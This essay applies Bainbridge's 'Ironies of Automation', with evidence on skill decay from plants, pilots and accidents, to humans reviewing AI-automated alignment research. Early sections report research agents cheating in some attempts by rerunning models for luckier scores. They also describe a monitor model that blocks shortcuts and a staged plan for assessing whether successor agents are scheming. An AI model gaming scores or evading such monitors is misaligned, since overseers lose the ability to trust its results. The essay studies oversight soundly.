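# Ironies of Automation for Humans Who Only Monitor and Take Over, and What They Mean for Alignment Research

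## Background on automated control and automated alignment research

"Ironies of automation" is a phrase from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used it as the title of a short 1983 paper, where she argued that automating a process leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails, but takes away the practice they need to step in. She had process plants and flight decks in mind. AI developers now intend to automate a very different kind of work, research on making AI systems safe, and their plans leave human researchers to check what the machines produce. Human-factors findings about plants and aircraft may apply to these researchers too, but only to the extent that the two jobs are alike.

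### From running a process to watching it

Suppose a tank in a chemical plant has to stay at 80 degrees while cold liquid flows in and steam heats it through a coil. Before automation, a worker read the thermometer, opened the steam valve a little if the reading was low, waited, and read it again. An automatic controller does the same job without the worker. A sensor measures the temperature, the controller subtracts the reading from the target, called the set point, and a motor moves the valve by an amount that depends on how large the gap is and how long it has lasted. This cycle, called a control loop, repeats every second or faster. A refinery has hundreds of these loops, and from the late 1950s companies began to add computers that adjusted the set points as well. Control rooms came to display a whole site's readings to a handful of people.

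Those people are operators. From here on, the word covers anyone responsible for an automated process, including pilots. Operators spend most of their time monitoring, which means watching the process to notice when it goes wrong. The rest of the job is takeover, which means resuming the machine's work when it has failed or when the operator no longer trusts it. Suppose scale builds up on the heating coil. Less heat gets through, so the controller keeps opening the steam valve further until it is fully open and the temperature starts to drop. An alarm sounds. The operator switches the loop to manual, tries to work out the cause, and either controls the tank by hand or shuts it down. Plants also have separate automatic trips that stop equipment at a dangerous limit, so the operator is seldom the last protection, but someone still has to deal with faults the designers did not foresee.

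Airliner cockpits also became more automated. An airliner crossing an ocean in the 1950s might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer besides its two pilots. Better instruments and computers replaced those three crew members, and manufacturers designed most of the new airliners of the 1980s for only two pilots. The crew of such an aircraft enters the route into a flight management computer before departure. The computer works out speeds, heights and turns, and the autopilot and automatic throttle carry them out, often from soon after take-off until shortly before landing. Airlines call the pilot who is not at the controls the "pilot monitoring". If the airspeed sensors disagree, the autopilot may disconnect with a warning tone, and a pilot who has not touched the controls for hours must fly by hand at once, perhaps in cloud at night. A plant operator usually has minutes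 to take over, and sometimes much longer.

Automating these tasks made sense. Automatic controllers hold a temperature more steadily than people do by hand, and flying became far safer over the same decades, partly because of automation.

### What alignment research consists of

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* defines the "alignment problem" as the challenge of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. The problem concerns what the system is trying to do, not how capable it is or how moral its user is. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do.

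For example, a sycophantic language model gives up a correct answer when the user states a wrong belief. A researcher who wants to fix this needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, to measure how bad the problem is. The researcher then comes up with a way to retrain the model, trains it, and tests it again. The researcher also has to check that the fix works on unfamiliar kinds of questions and hasn't made the model worse at other things. Most ideas fail, so the researcher usually has to repeat the process with a new one.

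In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave nearly all of this loop to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks with little human direction. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts and compliance with "jailbreaks", which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The models they were trying to fix had freely downloadable weights and 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial system has.

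Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. A second AI system, acting as a monitor, read the code and blocked forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

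closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the small model's score before the agent's training, and the optimum is the best possible score. A method that lifts a model from 0.5 to 0.6 on a benchmark with a ceiling of 1 therefore closes a fifth of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their closed fractions. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. One more benchmark for each failure was hidden from the agents.

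Models treated with the agents' leading method outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every condition they also appeared when another AI system questioned the treated models in scenarios it invented.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods. Each researcher had done at least a year of technical AI safety work and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and supplied 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. Agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs that did not.

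Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try again after failing. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. The comparison does show that agents can search a space of methods at a scale no person could match, for about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

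Another reservation is that the check for collateral damage was coarse and could miss a loss of around 11 points on a test of general ability. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A later scan of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but none of those attempts became a reported result. The largest limitation is that all ten failures already had benchmarks, and people had selected them and read samples of questions and answers by hand before the agents began. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research in which nobody has a reliable test of success. The paper's current title is fairer than an earlier one because it drops the word "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

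Another experiment was closer to real practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

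### The plan to hand the research over in stages

AI companies have wanted to automate alignment research for some time. In 2023, a team at OpenAI announced that it meant to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", arguing that people would not be able to supervise systems much more intelligent than themselves. That team no longer exists, but interest in the idea has continued. Much of the motive is speed. If AI systems speed up the building of their successors, human safety researchers expect to fall behind unless they automate too. Anthropic gives the same reason in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). There are also few of these researchers. Transformer estimates that catastrophic AI risk had about 100 full-time researchers when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model and about 600 by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research.

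The clearest outline of the plan comes from critics of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, work at the UK's AI Security Institute and argue that research of this kind could contain errors that nobody notices. Before making that case they set out what they are criticising. They picture AI development as a series of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on the alignment of Agent N+1. What they deliver at the end is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

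P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The procedure needs a trustworthy Agent 0 to start from. It also relies on each step in capability being small, so that every agent is up to the research its successor requires.

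The human role changes as the number of agents grows. At an early stage, people set the targets and research directions, while agents improve scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and watch other models' output for bad behaviour. People then assemble the evidence into a safety assessment and still make the most important judgements: whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a better score reflects a better model or a gamed metric, and whether the tests are broad enough. But an agent told to probe a model for weaknesses also has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and these small choices affect the larger judgements people make later.

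At a later stage, the agents invent new lines of research and new metrics, and they increasingly write the safety assessments, using concepts that may become unfamiliar to human readers. People evaluate the agents' work, steer at a high level and decide where resources go. Bowkis and colleagues compare these people to a funding body that evaluates the outputs of a research grant. A reviewer is a human researcher in this position, who judges research agents' work and can reject or redo it, but does not routinely do such work.

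### How far the handover has gone

Late 2026 falls in the early stage of this outline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to enlarge, halt or release a system.

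The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

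The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23. AI also appears to perform less well on work inside companies than on test suites. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were converted from another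 capability index rather than measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The results on judgement are more telling for alignment research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too, as METR rates recent models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) helps explain this pattern. It separates running alignment experiments, which suits current agents well, from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which includes designing benchmarks. In the August study,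 people did the conceptual work.

It is hard to tell from outside how much all this speeds up research overall. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

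Human researchers still do a good deal of alignment research, and few of them only review yet. But the plan leads to that role, and the August study shows some of what it would involve. The study's agents produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them, so each method came with a short paper for a person to read.

The reviewer's job seems similar to the operator's. A machine does the work, and a person watches for trouble and is supposed to be able to step in. But the operator of the heated tank knows that the temperature should be 80 degrees, whereas a reviewer often has no agreed standard for a correct result. On the other hand, a reviewer can stop to think without causing an accident, and a doubtful experiment can usually wait a week. Given these differences, is a reviewer of AI-produced alignment research still like the operator, responsible for work that the job itself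 makes harder to judge and to take over?

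## Bainbridge's argument, premise by premise

The answer depends on why the operator's job becomes harder. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gives several reasons, and some could be true even if others are false. She ran no experiment for the five-page paper and drew mostly on other people's studies.

Many engineers at the time wanted fewer operators rather than better-prepared ones. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and operators' errors contributed. Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that managers, designers and regulators called for removing people from such systems. Bainbridge thought automation could not achieve this, since even a highly automated power network needs people to supervise, adjust and maintain it. She defined an irony as a combination of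 circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. The word "may" is necessary because the argument depends on conditions that some plants don't meet.

### The argument from lost practice

Her main argument is about takeover. She doesn't number the steps, but they run roughly like this:

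1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest.
2. The rest is mostly monitoring and takeover.
3. To take over well, an operator needs manual skill, knowledge that comes to mind when it is useful, and a current picture of the process.
4. Operators build and keep up all three by running the process.
5. Automation takes the running away from them.
6. Therefore operators who only monitor become less able to take over.
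7. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, and abnormal conditions demand more skill than normal ones.
8. Therefore operators are least able to control the process when it most depends on them.

Bainbridge starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to design the operator out of the system. But designers also make mistakes, and she says these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She gives no figures, as people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret. The designer also leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. For instance, normal running and shutdown may be automatic, while start-up and faults remain manual. Nobody planned these tasks as a job for a person, so the operator may get an arbitrary collection of them and little help.

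Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, identify an assumption behind this kind of design that Bainbridge did not discuss explicitly. They call it the substitution principle, the belief that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave everything else as it was. That works only if the parts of a system don't affect each other, and in the heated tank they do. A controller can take over adjusting the steam valve to keep the temperature at 80 degrees, but the operator then loses the practice needed to rescue the tank when the controller fails.

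Manual skill, one of the three requirements, includes knowing how much a given turn of the valve will change the temperature and how long the change will take. An experienced operator who knows this can raise the tank from 80 degrees to 90 smoothly, with a few valve movements and without waiting for each reading. A novice opens the valve, sees too little happen, opens it further and overshoots, then closes it too far and sends the temperature below the target. Bainbridge cites several studies that found this difference. She says that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially this feel for amount and timing. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the tank like a novice.

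Such an operator also has trouble working out what is wrong. If the temperature swings after a takeover, the cause could be the original fault or the operator's own clumsy corrections, and the readings may look the same either way. Fixing those corrections then adds to the operator's work. This is plausible, but Bainbridge cites studies only for the gap between novices and experts, not for skill decay (the loss of an acquired skill through lack of use), which later researchers had to measure.

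Operators most need knowledge of the process when a fault is new, because they have to invent a strategy rather than remember one. Bainbridge gives two reasons why monitoring undermines this knowledge. First, people forget what they rarely use. Her example is a school subject that readers once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. Second, people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators who learn it in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it.

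The second reason applies even to operators who never had manual skills to lose. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of their monitors, who had once run them by hand. Later generations would not have had that experience and could not be expected to have the same skills. If she was right, a plant's early record after automation is a poor guide to its later one. The first monitors may cope well with failures for twenty years, and their employer may conclude that monitoring keeps people competent, when their competence came from a manual job that no longer exists.

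The third requirement is a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noticed that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides readings, the picture they built up included predictions about what the plant would do next and decisions about what they would do themselves. She called this "working storage". Later researchers use "situation awareness" for much the same thing, a person's current grasp of what a process is doing, why, and what it will do next.

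Even the most experienced operator lacks this picture on arrival, and so does one who has been sitting in front of an automated process without taking part in it. Simulator practice might preserve manual control skills, but operators can't learn from it what the real plant has been doing for the past hour. If they have to act immediately, they have very little information to go on.

These weaknesses matter more because operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. In the tank with scale on its heating coil, the old valve positions no longer deliver the same heat, so an operator who remembers them perfectly will still get the temperature wrong. The controller, by compensating for the scale, has also prevented the early drop in temperature that would have warned a person. Bainbridge calls this camouflage, and warns that the trend may not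 become visible until it is beyond control. She concludes that the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at this point, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier.

The weakest premise is that people stay able to run a process only by running it. This seems close to true of operators' picture of the current state of the process. It is true of their skill and knowledge only if the employer provides no other practice, and Bainbridge herself suggests simulators and short periods of manual control.

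### The separate argument about monitoring

It might seem that the operator could avoid all this by simply watching the machine and calling a supervisor when it goes wrong. But the supervisor may be just as out of practice. Bainbridge also thinks that watching is much harder than it sounds, for reasons that don't depend on lost skill:

1. People cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and still attend to it effectively.
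2. Reliable automation gives them such a display.
3. Therefore an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
4. Companies install the automation because it does the job better than the operator.
5. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions by making them again, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.
6. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor basis for judging them.
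7. Therefore the operator has no dependable way to tell whether the machine is working properly.

The half-hour figure comes from vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Bainbridge stresses that the limit applies even to highly motivated people, so telling operators to concentrate will not help. The traditional method of making them keep a log will not help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but an operator who has seen the automation work properly for months won't watch it closely, and can't tell from a silent alarm whether all is well or the alarm is broken.

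Even an operator who never got bored would have trouble judging the machine's decisions. Part of the problem is missing information. In a batch process, the temperature might have to rise for an hour, hold steady and then fall slowly. A reading of 70 degrees can be right at one moment and wrong at another, so the operator has to know the planned path. Special training or a better display can provide that knowledge. The problem is harder when the computer weighs more variables than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria. No operator can then check in real time that it is following its rules, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's task "impossible". She also asks whose decision should count when the operator and the computer disagree, if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task.

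That claim is too strong in general. It assumes that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it, which is often false. Anyone can see that a tank is boiling over, however sophisticated its controller is. The argument works best when a bad decision looks much like a good one until its consequences appear.

### Why success makes training more important

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night-shift operators would turn off the automation and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. She does not report how the operators explained this, and they may have been bored. She interprets it as a sign that skill matters to people, partly because it lets them know they could take over if they had to. A job without skill is dull but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives workers no chance to acquire or keep the abilities they need to meet that responsibility. Workers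 also lose status, and she notes that they may insist on high pay as the last remaining symbol of it.

But Bainbridge does not think automation always makes people miserable. In a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or by good automatic equipment. A greater sense of achievement was also associated with controllable processes, well-designed controls and varied work. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the quality of a job depends on more than how much of it a machine does.

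The night shift found its own way to practise, but operators usually get their practice from failures. In a plant where alarms go off throughout the day, they get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. Engineers who make the plant more reliable also remove that experience. The plant still needs someone who can handle the failure that comes once in five years, so the company has to pay for practice it used to get for nothing. This is why Bainbridge says that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

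Training also becomes harder to design. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators have to learn general strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Companies also see little immediate return on preparing people for something that hardly ever happens. Strauch observes that training costs money and brings in no revenue, and that companies have little economic reason to do more of it than regulators require. He mentions that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013 required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

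### Conditions that limit the argument

How much this matters depends on how fast the process can go wrong and how much it costs to stop. If shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends making it automatic. The operator can then look for the fault without the plant getting worse. If the process is safe to leave for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

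Failures at the other extreme develop within seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors. A practised operator who had been running the reactor all morning would be no more use than a rusty one. Bainbridge says that such a process needs a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

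The argument from lost practice is therefore strongest between these extremes, when the process cannot be stopped and a person has enough time to make a difference but too little to recover lost skill or work out the state of the process. An aircraft in flight is an example. Bainbridge lists other factors that matter, including the size and complexity of the process, how often it or its controls fail, and the qualities of the operator.

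Automation does not always leave people worse off in an emergency. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In the same year, Johannsen and Rouse reported that pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They explained that the autopilot freed the pilots to think. Someone with too much to do may gain more from the machine's help than they lose by not controlling it manually.

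Bainbridge ends by remarking that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". She is complimenting the researchers whose ideas for helping operators she has just reviewed, not reporting a finding about operators, but the remark fits the rest of her paper. Someone with a week to investigate can rebuild a mental picture of the process, look up what they have forgotten, and manage without fine manual skill. Extra time helps less if they never acquired the underlying knowledge or can't recognise a bad decision.

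### Whether the ironies went away

Bainbridge's paper has been influential. Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited it by November 2016, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) now applies it to people who oversee AI agents. It is harder to establish whether events have confirmed Bainbridge's argument.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, revisited Bainbridge's argument using case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that "the ironies are still there". They also found a new irony in cloud computing, where low prices can make systems less dependable because developers bypass their company's procedures. They argue that the more people depend on technology, the more they need skilled and well-practised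 people as a last line of defence. They acknowledge that relying on published cases makes it difficult to tell how widespread the problems are.

Strauch compares the argument with accidents, several of which he had helped to investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. One involved the cruise ship Crown Princess. Its captain and second-in-command had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on how far it could turn, partly to silence the alarms, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the turns grew worse, the mate switched to manual steering, and his corrections made the ship swing further each time until it leaned over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Skill decay may have had little to do with these swings, even though they look just like those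 of Bainbridge's novice. The mate did not know what settings his superiors had chosen, and investigators criticised the crew's training on the system.

Another case matches her warning about camouflage. A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the imbalance, until it could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control and landed the damaged aircraft safely in San Francisco. Investigators thought the crew would probably have avoided the dive if the captain had taken manual control promptly.

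The most awkward case for Bainbridge's closing optimism is the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours the operators believed the cause was a harmless gap in the flow, and they restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out of the break. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same mistaken explanation. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons. The operators and supervisors had far longer to respond than any pilot and could have left the pumps off, but the extra time did not help while they were sure they already knew the cause.

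Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so as long as developers cannot guarantee systems free of unexpected faults, because the public and regulators will keep demanding human involvement. But he also reports that accidents had become much rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. As of 2017, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash had been four years earlier, at San Francisco. He attributes the decline to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training.

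These two findings are compatible, because the number of accidents depends on two things:

accidents per year = (times per year the operator has to step in) × (share of those times the operator fails)

Suppose that better automation cuts the number of times an operator must take over from 100 a year to 5, while lack of practice raises the chance of failing at each takeover from 2% to 20%. Accidents fall from two a year to one, even though the operator is now ten times as likely to fail when taking over. Bainbridge's argument is about that chance of failure, so a falling accident rate doesn't refute it. A collection of accidents doesn't confirm it either, because it leaves out every takeover the operator handled successfully.

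The same difficulty affects a recent attack on the whole field. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, cite Bainbridge among researchers who have warned for decades that people supervise automation poorly, and say such predictions have held up badly. Their main example is Tesla, which kept developing its driver-assistance software despite the warnings. They see no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents, and they cite research in which drivers stayed alert enough to deal with difficult situations. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) objects that they ignore safety recalls and many documented crashes and deaths involving the cars. The deaths show that drivers cannot always make up for the system's failures. But to test Bainbridge's prediction, we would need to know how often drivers fail when they need to take over,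 and whether those who have relied on the software for years fail more often than those who still do most of the driving.

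## Losing a skill by not using it, and never acquiring it

A driver who relies on automation for years and then fails in an emergency may have lost the ability to drive well or may never have had it. A failed takeover looks much the same in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting failures and need different evidence for each.

### Three ways to lack a skill

Suppose an operator controlled the plant's heated tank by hand for ten years and has only monitored it in the ten years since the company automated it. If she now overshoots the target temperature when she once would not have, her skill has decayed and she needs a refresher course. A newcomer who joined after automation also overshoots, but he never acquired the skill, so he needs to be taught from the beginning. An engineer at the plant has forgotten how to calculate steam requirements on a slide rule. Her skill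 has decayed too, but she needs no retraining because the skill is obsolete now that any phone can do the calculation.

One practical way to tell whether someone has lost a skill or never had it is to see how fast they improve with practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, recounts some very early experiments in which psychologists used themselves as subjects. One taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then started again. People in these experiments usually performed worse after the break than before it, but they needed less time to relearn the skill than to learn it. A veteran operator returning to manual control may therefore do as badly as a newcomer on the first day but much better by the end of the month. Faster relearning doesn't help her if an emergency, such as an overheating tank, happens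 on the first day.

A skill is obsolete only if the person will never have to do the work without the tool, which can be hard to judge while the tool is working. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. While the system was running, those skills must have seemed as dispensable as knowing how to use a slide rule. An operator who is responsible for takeover cannot assume they will never have to work without the automation.

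### How quickly unused skills fade

To measure decay, researchers train people, test them, leave them without practice for a while and test them again. They usually express the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

d = (average score after disuse − average score after training) / standard deviation of scores

If d is −1, the average person has fallen to a level that about 84% of people exceeded just after training.

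The best-known attempt to combine such experiments is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who gathered 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reproduces their estimates for 178 of these results:

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
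| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Longer gaps went with larger losses overall, but the table is a poor guide to how fast any particular skill fades. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less. Each row also combines different experiments on different tasks, and some rows contain very few experiments, which is why the table seems to show people losing a skill within two weeks and recovering half of it by the third month.

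Performance fell more on mainly cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on mainly physical ones (1.15 versus 0.75 standard deviations). Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by only 0.33. People who are out of practice may therefore work at nearly their old pace but make more mistakes, although the accuracy and speed figures come largely from different tasks.

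Some of the tasks in this collection, such as memorising nonsense syllables, have little to do with real jobs. When Tatel reanalysed the research published before 1999 using only skills that involve movement, the loss of accuracy in the first week shrank to 0.13 standard deviations, but losses after six months or more were still above one standard deviation. In a smaller 2013 meta-analysis limited to training relevant to workplaces, Wang and colleagues also found milder decay, at 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months. Like Arthur and colleagues, they found that people keep physical skills better than cognitive ones.

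Tatel then analysed a much larger and more recent literature, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, many of them about medical procedures. The loss of accuracy grew by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and the loss of speed by about 0.06. At that rate, the average person's accuracy is more than a full standard deviation lower after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article on almost the same set of results, reports that half of the accuracy gained in training is gone after about six and a half months, and half of the gain in speed after about 13.

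Occasional chances to perform the task slowed the loss of accuracy. People also retained their skill better on complex tasks than on simple ones, and better on real tasks than on laboratory exercises. The real tasks were generally more complex, so it is hard to tell whether realism or complexity made the difference. The evidence did not consistently support an old belief that people retain continuous activities, such as steering, better than fixed sequences, such as dismantling a rifle.

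These are the best available estimates of how fast skills fade, but they leave out the skills that seem to fade fastest. Tatel included only tasks with a physical action, so diagnosing a fault in an industrial plant and explaining it to a colleague would not count. Most people in these experiments had also learned the skill recently. Someone who has practised for twenty years may well lose it more slowly, and testing that requires studies of working professionals.

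### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots today, by contrast, fly constantly but leave most of these tasks to computers.

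In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same split appears in such pilots. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. With different amounts of automation switched off, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

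The pilots' manual flying was rusty but mostly sound. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot which way to move the controls turned off. Even so, they did not miss significantly more of their assigned courses, altitudes and speeds when they flew the arrival and approach by hand than when they used the autopilot. They had more trouble with the missed approach, the busiest phase, where they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

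The pilots did much worse at navigation, which they had to do with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All 16 had learned this thoroughly in their original training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they did not keep asking themselves where they were and what came next. Only one completed the three phases without a significant navigation error. Four read a lower altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum safe height for the approach.

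Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, and five never visibly checked the other altimeters, which were working. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said their airline gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because that practice covered only a few familiar faults.

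Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their results don't directly measure decay. The pilots said their original training was good, but the researchers had no scores from that time. For navigation, decay is the most likely explanation, since a pilot who had always made these errors would probably not have qualified. It is less certain for fault-finding. Three of the 16 pilots said they had never had much training in it, and a pilot who cannot diagnose a failed airspeed system may never have been able to.

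The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. With only 16 pilots, this is weak evidence. Pilots who daydream may have been worse navigators from the start, or may have been distracted on the day.

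Finer measurements show that hand control does suffer from lack of practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times the flying hours, but because long-haul pilots make few flights, they had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. In a simulator, the autopilot disconnected and each pilot had to follow the radio beam to the runway by hand. Seven captains strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licences, compared with two first officers. But the captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

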